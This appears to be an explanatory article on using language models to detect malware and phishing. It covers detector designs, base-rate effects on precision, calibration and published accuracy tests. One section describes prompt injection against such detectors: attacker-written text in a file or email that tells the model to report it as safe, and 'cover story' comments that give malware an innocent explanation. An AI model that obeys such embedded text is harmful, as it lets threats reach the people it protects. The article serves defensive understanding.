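# Reliability of language models for detecting malware and phishing

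## How language models are used to detect malware and phishing

Malware is software that harms whoever runs it, for example by stealing passwords, locking files for ransom or giving an outsider control of the computer. Phishing is impersonating someone the victim trusts, through emails, messages or websites, to get a password, a payment or a click on a malicious file. The two overlap because email is a cheap way to deliver malware. In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 191,561 complaints about phishing or spoofing, more than about any other crime, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day that year, according to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026).

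No security team can read that much by hand, so many now pass part of the work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language-model detector is any system that uses such a model to decide, or help decide, whether something is malicious or benign. Other software selects the text the model reads, and a person or another program acts on the answer, so the same model can do well in one system and badly in another.

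### The older methods

The simplest detector is a signature, a short sequence of bytes that occurs in a known piece of malware and nowhere else. An analyst finds the sequence, and a scanner blocks every file that contains it. Saul and colleagues point out that signatures take a lot of human work, are easy to evade, and do little against previously unseen malware.

Classifiers trained on file features use static analysis, examining a file without running it. Software measures properties of the file, such as its headers, the system functions it imports and the mix of bytes in it, and a statistical model learns which combinations are associated with malware. This is fast and takes little computing power. But an attacker can change many of these properties without changing what the program does, for instance by packing it so that its real contents are unpacked only when it runs. Accuracy also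 tends to fall as new malware becomes less like the training data, a problem known as concept drift.

A sandbox gets around packing by running the program in an isolated machine and logging which processes start, which files change, and which servers the program contacts. Behaviour is harder to disguise than the bytes of a file, since the malware still has to carry out the attack. But the log covers only what the program did in that machine during that run.

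Email filters also check reputation, using lists of senders, links and attachments with a good or bad history. These checks are quick but nearly useless against a web domain that the attacker has just registered. Microsoft's email product combines all of these methods, running reputation checks, antivirus engines and trained classifiers before delivery and further checks afterwards. Language models have mostly supplemented such systems rather than replaced them.

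### Four designs

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of labelled examples. To build a classifier, developers collect files whose status they know, turn each one into text, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The model can then take a new file in the same format and return a label or a score, often with no explanation. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, MalBERT, which reads the source code of Android apps. Larger models can also be fine-tuned. In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 100 smallest malicious and 100 smallest benign files. They chose small files to save money and stay within the model's length limits, although a detector will also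 have to classify large programs. Fine-tuned models suffer from concept drift too, so developers have to keep retraining them.

A security team can use a general model without training it. Software collects evidence about the item, adds it below a set of written instructions, and requests a verdict in a fixed format that another program can read. The instructions matter a good deal. Chawla and Prasad instructed their models to act as malware experts, look for suspicious functions, and answer only True or False. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) allowed four answers (benign, suspicious, malicious and unknown) and instructed the model not to treat one suspicious function as proof. If a model can answer only True or False, it has to guess when evidence is missing. Allowing "unknown" lets it abstain, but someone then has to decide how to handle those items.

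Prompts for email work the same way. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three general models on emails: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) contains several versions of the instructions for such a detector. One tells the model to check mainly whether the links in an email lead to the sender's own domain. A stricter one tells it to block any email it is unsure about, on the ground that a miss is worse than a false alarm. Another warns that attackers can register their own domain so that the sender and links match. Whoever writes the prompt therefore sets a balance between false alarms and misses, even if unintentionally.

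In one variant, tested by Choi, the model lists claims about the file instead of giving a verdict. Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. Ordinary software multiplies the category's fixed weight by a multiplier for the severity, then adds up the results. For example, a claim of suspicious system calls (weight 2.2) at severity 4 (multiplier 1.25) adds 2.75, and a sign of innocence such as a trusted signature (weight −1.5) at severity 3 (multiplier 1) subtracts 1.5, for a total of 1.25. Files below a threshold count as benign, files at twice the threshold or more as malicious, and the rest as suspicious. An analyst can see where a score came from and change the weights without running the model again. However, all six models that Choi tested were right more often when they gave a verdict directly.

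An agent is a model that can call tools. It starts from an alert and requests a piece of evidence, such as all recent emails to one employee. Software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model then requests more evidence, and the process repeats until it writes a report. Microsoft's Project Ire applies this design to software files, while VirusTotal's Code Insight is closer to a prompted model.

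*LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested agents of this kind in simulated companies with hundreds of thousands of logged events, using 74 attack scenarios and up to 20 model calls per investigation. The researchers compared the agents with fixed playbooks they wrote themselves, in which software makes the same checks every time and the model only writes up the result. The phishing playbook has 19 steps, from looking up the recipient and the sender's history to checking for strange sign-ins and for programs that started after the email arrived. The agents did better than the playbooks. With GPT-5.5, they found 82 to 88% of the addresses, domains and links that belonged to the attack, but only 61 to 72% of what they listed was correct. With four other models, 40 to 85% of what they listed was correct. An agent's early mistake can do a lot of harm because it affects every later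 search. The researchers work for a security vendor. Every scenario contains a real attack, so the test doesn't measure how often agents would raise the alarm over a harmless alert.

In the remaining design, the language model writes detection rules and ordinary software runs them, so the model never processes most files. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a system in which a model drafts rules from samples of malicious packages, merges them, and passes them to a compiler. The rules are written in YARA and Semgrep, two standard languages for describing patterns in files and code. When a rule fails to compile, the model receives the error message and repairs the rule. This process guarantees that the rules run, but not that they identify malicious packages correctly.

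Saul and colleagues added the missing check against benign files. They had Gemini 3 Pro read sandbox reports for 4,307 malware samples and write 13,998 detection rules, then discarded every rule that was faulty, was too slow or matched any of 7,006 benign files. This left 8,648 rules. The check caught plausible mistakes. For example, Gemini had called one harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings, but a rule based on that behaviour matched 158 of the benign files (2.3%). The system groups near-duplicate rules, then labels a file benign if no rule matches it and malicious if more than six groups match. It sends the remaining files to the model for a verdict.

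### What the model reads, and what gets cut

All four designs can work from the same kinds of evidence, and each kind has a blind spot.

| Input | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Headers, imports and strings | The file's structure, the system functions it can call, the readable text inside it | Packed or encrypted contents; whether a listed function ever runs |
| Decompiled code | Approximate source code, rebuilt from the compiled program | Most original names and comments |
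| Sandbox report | Processes, file changes and network traffic from one run | Anything that run did not trigger |
| Email text and headers | The message, the stated sender, the route it took | Whether a genuine account is in the wrong hands |
| Web address | The domain and path | The page behind it |
| Page code | Text, forms and scripts | How the page looks to a visitor |
| Screenshot | The page as the victim sees it | Where the form sends the password |

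In the part of Choi's work that used sandbox evidence, each program ran for 60 seconds, so the log would have shown no malicious activity from malware that waited two minutes before acting.

Decompiled programs can also be too long for a model to process. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, which developers measure in tokens (pieces of text of roughly four characters in English). In Chawla and Prasad's collection, a 187 KB piece of malware grew to about 2.5 MB of text when decompiled, or just over 600,000 tokens at that rate. They left out the files that did not fit, which made up most of the collection, and could use about 240 of 428 malicious files and 365 of 991 benign ones. Because context windows differ in size, the models did not all receive the same files.

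A deployed detector cannot skip large files, so it has to shorten them. Choi's system caps the number of items of each kind. When it uses decompiled code, it drops very short functions, then puts those that have the original developer's names first, followed by the longest. These rules are sensible, but a short harmful routine inside a big program may still never reach the model, and the attacker controls the program's size and function names. Another approach is to summarise the code piece by piece and judge the summaries, but any detail left out of the first summary is lost. Larger context windows help. Earlier neural networks for sandbox reports had to cut the reports short, whereas Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the full behaviour records. Even when everything fits, models can miss a passage in the middle of a very long text.

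### The attacker writes the evidence

A language-model detector relies mostly on material the attacker wrote, including the program, the text inside it, the email and the fake login page. Some evidence comes from elsewhere, such as the age of a domain, the records of the recipient's own mail server and the sandbox log, though even the log is full of file names that the attacker chose. Older classifiers also depend on attacker-written material, but language models add a risk because they follow instructions, which the attacker can include in that material.

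Prompt injection is text in the material under analysis that the model treats as an instruction, such as an order to report a file as safe. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software joins trusted instructions and outside data, in this case the security team's instructions and the attacker's file, into one sequence of tokens, and the same layers of the model process all of it. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers fixed by sending commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this fix is not available for prompt injection because a language model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between commands and data.

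Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, as Choi's prompts do, which makes attacks harder. The markers are themselves text, so they are not a hard security boundary, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) conclude in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that no defence inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection. They consider an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must decide whether it came from the trusted or the untrusted side. If both are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text are indistinguishable inside the model) to 1 (they never overlap). At a TV of 0.98, the error rate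 is 1%. It reaches zero only if there is no overlap, but the two kinds of text overlap from the start because the same word has the same initial representation on either side.

This result is weaker than it may sound. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that the overlap persists deeper in the model, where it matters most. "Not perfect" also doesn't measure how often attacks work, which has to be determined by experiment. The proof doesn't cover systems in which software outside the model decides which actions to allow. David C recommends this kind of design and, as a rule of thumb, giving a model that reads a stranger's text no more privileges than the stranger has.

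That rule is awkward for a detector because the attacker wants to influence its verdict, and taking away its other tools does not prevent that. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not be enough either, because the attacker could still use a cover-story attack, which is false text that gives no orders but offers an innocent explanation. For example, a comment might describe a password stealer as a company's backup tool. The model could still be misled by the comment because it is supposed to take everything in the file into account.

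### One attachment, from arrival to action

The harm an error causes depends on where it happens. For example, a clerk in the accounts department might receive an emailed spreadsheet that appears to be a supplier's invoice.

The mail filter is the first to check an incoming email. It compares the sender, links and attachment with known malicious ones and runs antivirus engines. A false alarm here can delay a real invoice, and perhaps a payment. A missed threat does little harm at this stage because more checks follow.

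The attachment then goes to a sandbox. Microsoft's version, Safe Attachments, opens the file in a virtual machine and typically finishes within 15 minutes. Depending on the settings, the clerk either waits for the whole email or gets the text at once with a placeholder for the attachment. If the sandbox flags the file, the email goes into quarantine, where by default only an administrator can review or release it. The clerk can request its release only if the organisation's policy allows it. By default, the system also blocks later copies of the same attachment, so one false alarm can block the file for everyone the supplier sends it to. If the spreadsheet is malicious and the sandbox misses it, the file reaches the clerk's inbox, where one click can run it.

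If the clerk finds the email odd and reports it, this creates an alert in the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of work, in which junior analysts do the triage (the first sorting of alerts), more experienced analysts investigate what the juniors pass on, and the most senior handle major incidents and hunt for intruders whom no alert has revealed. Triage is the dullest of these jobs, and the juniors have far too much of it. According to Microsoft figures in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025), 90% of the emails that users report are harmless, and clearing one can take an analyst up to 30 minutes. Analysts could therefore spend up to 45 hours on harmless emails for every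 100 reports.

Language models are now often used to triage reported emails. Microsoft's triage agent reads the text of the email, inspects its links and files, and gives a verdict. The emails it receives are hard to classify. In describing a similar system, Microsoft assumes that the emails have already passed the filters and lack the usual warning signs, such as a known malicious domain.

The agent's two possible errors have very different consequences. If it judges the email malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst, according to Microsoft's documentation. A false alarm then takes perhaps half an hour of the analyst's time, about what the report would have taken without the agent. If the agent judges the email harmless, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it. When that judgment is wrong, the agent has closed the report from the one person who noticed something, and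 quite possibly nobody will look at it again. Analysts can correct the agent, and for email alerts it can apply the correction to later cases, but someone first has to open the closed alert.

If the alert stays open and an analyst confirms it, the team may remove the email from every mailbox that received it, reset the clerk's password and cut the computer off from the network. If the email was a genuine invoice, the clerk loses a day's work and the supplier loses some goodwill. If the team does nothing about a real attack, the intruder can read the clerk's mail, learn who pays whom, and send a convincing request to change a bank account number. IC3 put 2025 losses from this type of fraud, called business email compromise, at $3 billion.

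## What error rates mean when attacks are rare

### Why every detector makes mistakes

No program can correctly sort every possible file into viruses and harmless programs. Cohen (1987) proved this by contradiction in *Computer Viruses*, defining a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects nothing if it is labeled a virus, and infects other programs if it is labeled harmless. The detector would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

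Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several other undecidable problems in malware analysis, including whether a program will unpack hidden code and whether it is waiting for a trigger before it attacks.

Cohen's argument still leaves room for useful detectors, because it produces one contrived program for each detector and sets no minimum error rate on ordinary files. Cohen also noted that for any particular virus there is a detector that can catch it, and suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch many viruses. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice even if nothing can work in theory.

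A more everyday source of error is that the same behaviour can be harmless or hostile depending on intent. Cohen describes a program that, with the user's permission, compresses other programs to save disk space and attaches itself to each one so that it can unpack them later. It fits the definition of a virus but is harmless. An intruder may install exactly the same remote-control tool that a help desk uses. An email asking for payment to a new bank account may use the same words whether it comes from the supplier or a fraudster. In such cases the detector can't tell from the item alone and needs other evidence.

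### Four outcomes and the measures built on them

A detector that answers malicious or benign can produce four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a malicious item that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it lets through. An abstention fits none of these, so testers have to decide whether to count it as a flag or a pass. The usual measures combine the four counts:

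- Recall is TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious items that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items that it flags.
- Precision is TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact malicious.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either of the two is low, and it ignores true negatives.
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It measures the correlation between verdicts and the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right).

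Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the most familiar measure but the least useful when attacks are rare. If 1% of files are malicious, a detector that labels every file benign is 99% accurate even though it detects no malware.

### From error rates to precision

Recall and the false positive rate each describe one kind of item, so they don't depend on how many malicious items there are. Precision does. Call the prevalence π, the recall R and the false positive rate F. The chance that a randomly chosen item is malicious and flagged is π × R. The chance that it is benign and flagged is (1 − π) × F. Precision is the first as a share of both together, which is Bayes' rule:

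precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Suppose a detector receives a million files, of which 1%, or 10,000, are malicious. Saul and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, working alone from sandbox reports, had a recall of 96.2% and a false positive rate of 8.8%. At those rates it would catch 9,620 malicious files and flag 87,120 of the 990,000 benign ones, so about nine flags in ten would be false. Their full system, which combines the model with other detectors, had a recall of 96.4% and a false positive rate of 0.03%. The table compares the model and the full system per million files.

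| Detector and prevalence | Threats caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 50% malicious | 481,000 | 44,000 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Model alone, 1% malicious | 9,620 | 87,120 | 10% | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Full system, 1% malicious | 9,640 | 297 | 97% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Full system, 0.1% malicious | 964 | 300 | 76% | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The top two rows show the same model. It looks excellent on a balanced test set, but at 1% prevalence it would overwhelm its users with false alarms. F1 and MCC fall along with precision, so a published F1 score means little without the prevalence in the test set. The two detectors have almost identical recall, so nearly all of the difference between 10% and 97% precision comes from the false positive rate.

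The formula implies that for at least half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the prevalence, even if the detector catches every attack.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that looks for intruders in a computer system's logs. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are malicious. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 70% only lowers precision to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 benign records, precision is about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the factor limiting such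 a detector's performance is its ability to suppress false alarms.

The site and its two daily intrusions are assumptions, and real prevalence is often just as uncertain. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible prevalence values. Prevalence also changes from one stage of checking to the next. A mail filter handles all incoming email, whereas about one in ten of the emails that users report is harmful, by Microsoft's figures.

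Precision also depends on how closely the benign items resemble attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which covers a related detection problem, one detector's precision at 2% prevalence was 11.7% when the other 98% of cases were plainly benign, and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. A test set full of easy benign files will therefore make a detector look better than it is.

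### Choosing a threshold

Many detectors return a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an item counts as malicious. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Any detector can reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so a recall figure is only informative alongside the false positive rate at the same threshold.

Detectors are easier to compare if testers fix a low false positive rate and report each detector's recall at that rate. For example, at 1% prevalence, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 16%, while one with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate has a precision of 90%, even though the first may look better.

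Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve instead. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that the detector scores a random malicious item above a random benign one. The area averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an area of 0.879, where 1 is perfect. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for every correct alarm at 2% prevalence.

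The right false positive rate depends on how many alerts the team can handle. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. At a false positive rate of 1%, analysts would receive about 500 legitimate emails a day, and at 1.5% they would receive about 750.

Hitting a chosen false positive rate is difficult, particularly with general language models. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that each email was phishing, and aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. Across the whole collection, Claude gave only 11 different probabilities and GPT-4o only 10, so moving the threshold past one of these values reclassifies every email that received it. When thresholds chosen on one set of emails were applied to another, the false positive rates were 4.0% for Claude and 1.5%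 for GPT-4o.

To limit the false positive rate, the researchers then scored 2,000 more legitimate emails and flagged a new email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored as high or higher. This method, conformal calibration, holds the expected false positive rate at or below 1% as long as future legitimate mail resembles those 2,000 emails. It reduced Claude's false positive rate to 0.8%, but also reduced its recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o's recall fell further, from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the nearest permissible threshold gave a false positive rate of only 0.1%. Averaging three varied runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores and a recall of 73.2%.

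BERT, a much older and smaller language model that the researchers had fine-tuned, gave 1,176 different scores and kept a recall of 99.5% under the same method. The comparison favours BERT because it was trained on emails from the same public collections as the test emails. A simple classifier could tell those collections apart 97.7% of the time, so BERT may partly have learned to recognise which collection an email came from. In addition, most of the emails labelled "phishing" were ordinary spam.

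### When a model says it is 95% sure

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging, which are not interchangeable. A prompted detector usually gives stated confidence, which is generated text like the rest of its answer. According to *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of model errors, models are often well calibrated after their initial training but lose that calibration in later training, so their stated confidence can be well above their accuracy.

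*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested the accuracy of four systems' stated probabilities on 1,500 emails, 740 of them phishing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of phishing and the truth (1 for phishing, 0 for legitimate), so always answering 50% scores 0.25. Expected calibration error is calculated by sorting answers into ten bands by stated probability, then averaging the gap between that probability and the actual share of phishing in each band. The best system, a specialised decision model called Jev 1.13, had a Brier score of 0.17 and a calibration error of 0.16, meaning its stated probabilities differed from the actual share of phishing by 16 percentage points on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick did worse on both measures. The systems saw the sender, the subject and a few summary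 features but not the body of the email, which probably made the task harder than in real use.

Jev also had a bad false positive rate, even though its 98% recall and 71% precision look respectable. Those figures imply that it flagged about 38% of the legitimate emails. At 1% prevalence, its precision would be under 3%.

Good calibration does not rule out systematic mistakes. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but always fails when it has to distinguish minutes from hours. Its calibration error is zero, but its mistakes are entirely predictable, and an attacker would look for that kind of weakness.

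Calibration also depends on prevalence. Suppose that on a balanced test set, 90% of the items scored 0.9 are malicious, which is odds of 9 to 1. At 1% prevalence, there are 99 benign items for each malicious one. If the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, the odds fall to 9 to 99, so an item scored 0.9 has about an 8% chance of being malicious.

### What a test with no false alarms proves

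A detector that raises no false alarms in a small test may still have a false positive rate well above zero. If its false positive rate is F, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent benign items is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when F is about 3/n. After n items with no false alarms, one can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, for any n above 30.

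If a detector flags none of 100 benign files, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate is about 3%. If it catches 96% of malicious files and 1% of files are malicious, its precision could therefore be anywhere from 24% to 100%. To support a claimed false alarm rate of 0.03%, a test would need about 10,000 benign files and no false alarms.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) describes a real case involving a new medical test for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. The test had screened 13,000 newborns without a positive result when the daughter of one of the researchers tested positive. By the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder was between 1.7% and 100%, and she turned out to be healthy.

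The rule assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the detector. The detection rules that Saul and colleagues kept had no false alarms on 7,006 benign files, which would suggest a false positive rate below about 0.04% for each rule. Together, those rules flagged 1.6% of benign files from later months. The combined rate was higher because thousands of small error rates add up, and because the researchers had picked the rules for doing well on the original 7,006 files.

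### Does a human check make false alarms acceptable?

If a person reviews every flag before any action is taken, a false alarm takes some of their time but blocks nothing. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* sets a ceiling of 10% on the false positive rate for email filtering, and says a higher rate might be acceptable for triage. A 10% ceiling is generous for a filter, because at 1% prevalence a detector with that false positive rate and perfect recall would have a precision of 9%.

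Having people check each alarm doesn't solve the problem for a detector that scans everything. Reviewing the 87,120 false alarms in the worked example would take more than 500 hours at 21 seconds each, and real investigations take far longer than 21 seconds. Axelsson also worried that operators would learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, but had no computer security experiments to support this.

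In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects people's judgments. Volunteers recruited largely through a university judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. (The "false alarm rate" in the title is this share, not the share of benign items that a detector flags.) The second group took about 40% longer. The median share of true alarms that participants passed on was 83% in the first group and 86% in the second, with no statistically significant difference. Median precision fell from 0.80 to 0.33, mostly because more of the second group's alarms were false. Someone who judged alarms as well as the typical member of the first group would have had a precision of about 0.39 on the second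 group's alarms.

So the experiment gives little sign that people become careless when 86% of alarms are false. It lasted under an hour, though, and the second group saw only seven true alarms, too few to rule out a moderate decline. Layman and Roden note that an earlier email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found a decline, but only when 99% of the items were harmless. Studies of other kinds of search have also found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as hard to reduce.

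The objection is much stronger for emails that users have already reported, because analysts would otherwise have to read all of them. About 90 of every 100 reported emails are harmless. A detector with the 8.8% false positive rate from the worked example would leave about eight of those for an analyst and clear the other 82, and more than half of its flags would be right. A fairly high false positive rate is reasonable here in exchange for better recall, since analysts read only the emails that the detector flags.

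## Accuracy tests on executables, scripts and sandbox reports

Language models catch most malware that nobody has altered to evade detection, but most models also flag far more harmless files than a good conventional classifier does. Published accuracy figures are hard to compare because each research team trains and tests on different files, as *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Windows malware detectors, points out. The most informative tests therefore have a language model and a cheaper classifier judge files from the same collection.

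### Prompted models

Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 1,000 sandbox reports, half from malware and half from benign programs. They had removed fields such as signature matches and the sandbox's verdict, so the model had to judge each program by its behaviour. It flagged 481 of the 500 malicious programs and 44 of the 500 benign ones, which gives the 96.2% recall and 8.8% false positive rate used in the worked example above. The researchers call that false positive rate too high for practical use. A conventional classifier tested on the same collection wrongly flagged about 0.1% of benign files.

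Of the other 19 malicious programs, Gemini classified 16 as harmless. It gave no verdict on the remaining three because Google's content filter blocked the reports as prohibited content. Counting a block as a malicious verdict would raise recall to 96.8% and add no false alarms in this sample, because the filter blocked no benign reports. Three cases are too few to justify a policy, and a filter that reacts to signs of hacking might also block reports on legitimate security tools. Letting blocked files through is riskier, though, because any malware that triggers the filter would then escape detection. Choi counts errors and "unknown" answers as wrong. They count as misses if the file is malware, but not as false alarms if it is benign, so a model can abstain on benign files without raising its false positive rate.

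Older models did much worse on decompiled code. Chawla and Prasad gave four older models decompiled programs from 2017, along with some static analysis data for each file. The file totals differ between models because the longest files exceeded some models' context windows.

| Model | Malware caught | Malware missed | Benign flagged | Benign passed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
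| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 264 | 91 | 52 | 312 | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 177 | 63 | 144 | 164 | 47% |
| Codestral | 169 | 65 | 104 | 65 | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 204 | 36 | 260 | 70 | 79% |

Llama had the highest recall of the four, 85%, but it also flagged 79% of the benign files, so a flag from it was weak evidence of malware. Gemini classified 80% of the files correctly. XGBoost, a standard program for building classifiers from many small decision trees, got 98.5% right using only static features.

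XGBoost had a big advantage here. Chawla and Prasad trained it on 1,200 of the 1,419 files in the collection, which left at most 219 for testing, and all the malware was backdoors (programs that give an outsider access to the computer). The language models had no training on the collection. Still, security companies do have labelled files to train on, so the comparison isn't unrealistic.

The same Llama model was far better at judging scripts. *Detection and Explanation of PowerShell Malware with Large Language Models* (Wang, Topolovec and colleagues) tested it and four other open models on 200 benign and 196 malicious PowerShell scripts. PowerShell is a scripting language built into Windows, and attackers like it because a script can run in memory without leaving a program on the disk.

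| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | 85.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 87.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 87.3% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 28.1% |

Llama's false positive rate was 3% on scripts and 79% on decompiled programs. The prompts and files also differed, but the most likely reason for the gap is that a script is already source code, with the names its author chose, while decompiled code has lost most of its original names. Even without training on PowerShell malware, four of the five models were also more accurate than the best older method in the comparison, a graph-based classifier with 87.7% accuracy.

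The reported accuracies, 84 to 92%, are up to two points lower than the error rates imply, so small differences between the models mean little. The scripts came from public GitHub repositories, and the models may have seen some of them during training. The researchers also removed all comments so that the models could not rely on them. This made the test a cleaner measure of code reading, but real scripts can contain any comments an attacker chooses to write.

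All five models missed the same four malicious scripts. Some collected account and network details, and others took screenshots or changed the dates on files, all of which an administrator might do for good reasons. VirusTotal checks files with more than 70 security products. On average, 18% of them flagged these four scripts as malicious, compared with 40% for the whole malicious set. The malicious label is debatable for scripts like these, so a better model would not necessarily flag them.

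### Models trained on malware

Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro on 200 of the 2017 files, then tested both the original and fine-tuned versions on 120 malware files from 2025 and 28 benign files. They chose drivers and system utilities as the benign files because these do many of the same low-level things as malware. The original version caught 71 of the malicious files (59%), compared with 74% of the 2017 malware. The fine-tuned version caught 101 (84%). False alarms rose from four to six, but with only 28 benign files that difference could easily be chance.

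Chawla and Prasad say that the fine-tuned model beat XGBoost on the newer files, but their tables contradict each other. One table lists four false alarms for XGBoost, which would put its accuracy at about 88%, against 83% for the fine-tuned model. Another gives XGBoost an accuracy of 74%, which is possible only if it flagged 24 of the 28 benign files. Two numbers were probably swapped, but it is unclear where, so the tables don't establish which detector was more accurate. In either case, XGBoost caught slightly more malware than the fine-tuned model, detecting 106 of 120 malicious files.

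Language models did clearly worse than conventional models in a much larger comparison, *Fine Tuning LLMs vs Non-Generative Machine Learning Models* (Balan, Simion and Gavriluţ, 2025). All three researchers work at the antivirus company Bitdefender and used its files and tools. They ran 136,383 programs in an emulator, which imitates a computer, and recorded the system functions each program called. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8×7B on about 96,000 of these records to score a program from 0 (very unlikely to be malware) to 9 (very likely). For comparison, they trained 18 conventional models on 600 yes-or-no features from the same records, such as whether a program called a certain function. The test set had 20,000 malicious and 20,000 benign programs.

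| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, flagging scores of 1 or more | 99.2% | 17.1% |
| Mistral, flagging scores of 5 or more | 96.3% | 16.7% |
| Mistral, flagging scores of 7 or more | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| One decision tree | 96.8% | 2.9% |
| Conventional models, flagging only if all agree | 79.4% | 1.0% |

Mistral was the best of the three language models, but it gave one benign program in six a score of 5 or more. Raising the threshold therefore barely lowered the false positive rate until the threshold was so high that the model missed most of the malware. A single decision tree matched Mistral's recall with about a sixth of the false alarms. Even the tree would be unusable on its own for blocking files on a customer's computer because, as the researchers note, a false alarm on a system file can disable the whole machine.

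Speed was an even bigger obstacle. The language models took 4 to 12 seconds per program on a machine with four graphics cards, while the conventional models took tens of milliseconds. An antivirus product that checks a file before letting it open can delay the user by a few hundred milliseconds at most. The language models also need more memory than most home computers have, and every update would require sending a very large file to every customer. Fine-tuning took 35 to 62 hours, compared with seconds for the conventional models. All three language models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones would probably be more accurate, but a newer model of the same size would need just as much memory.

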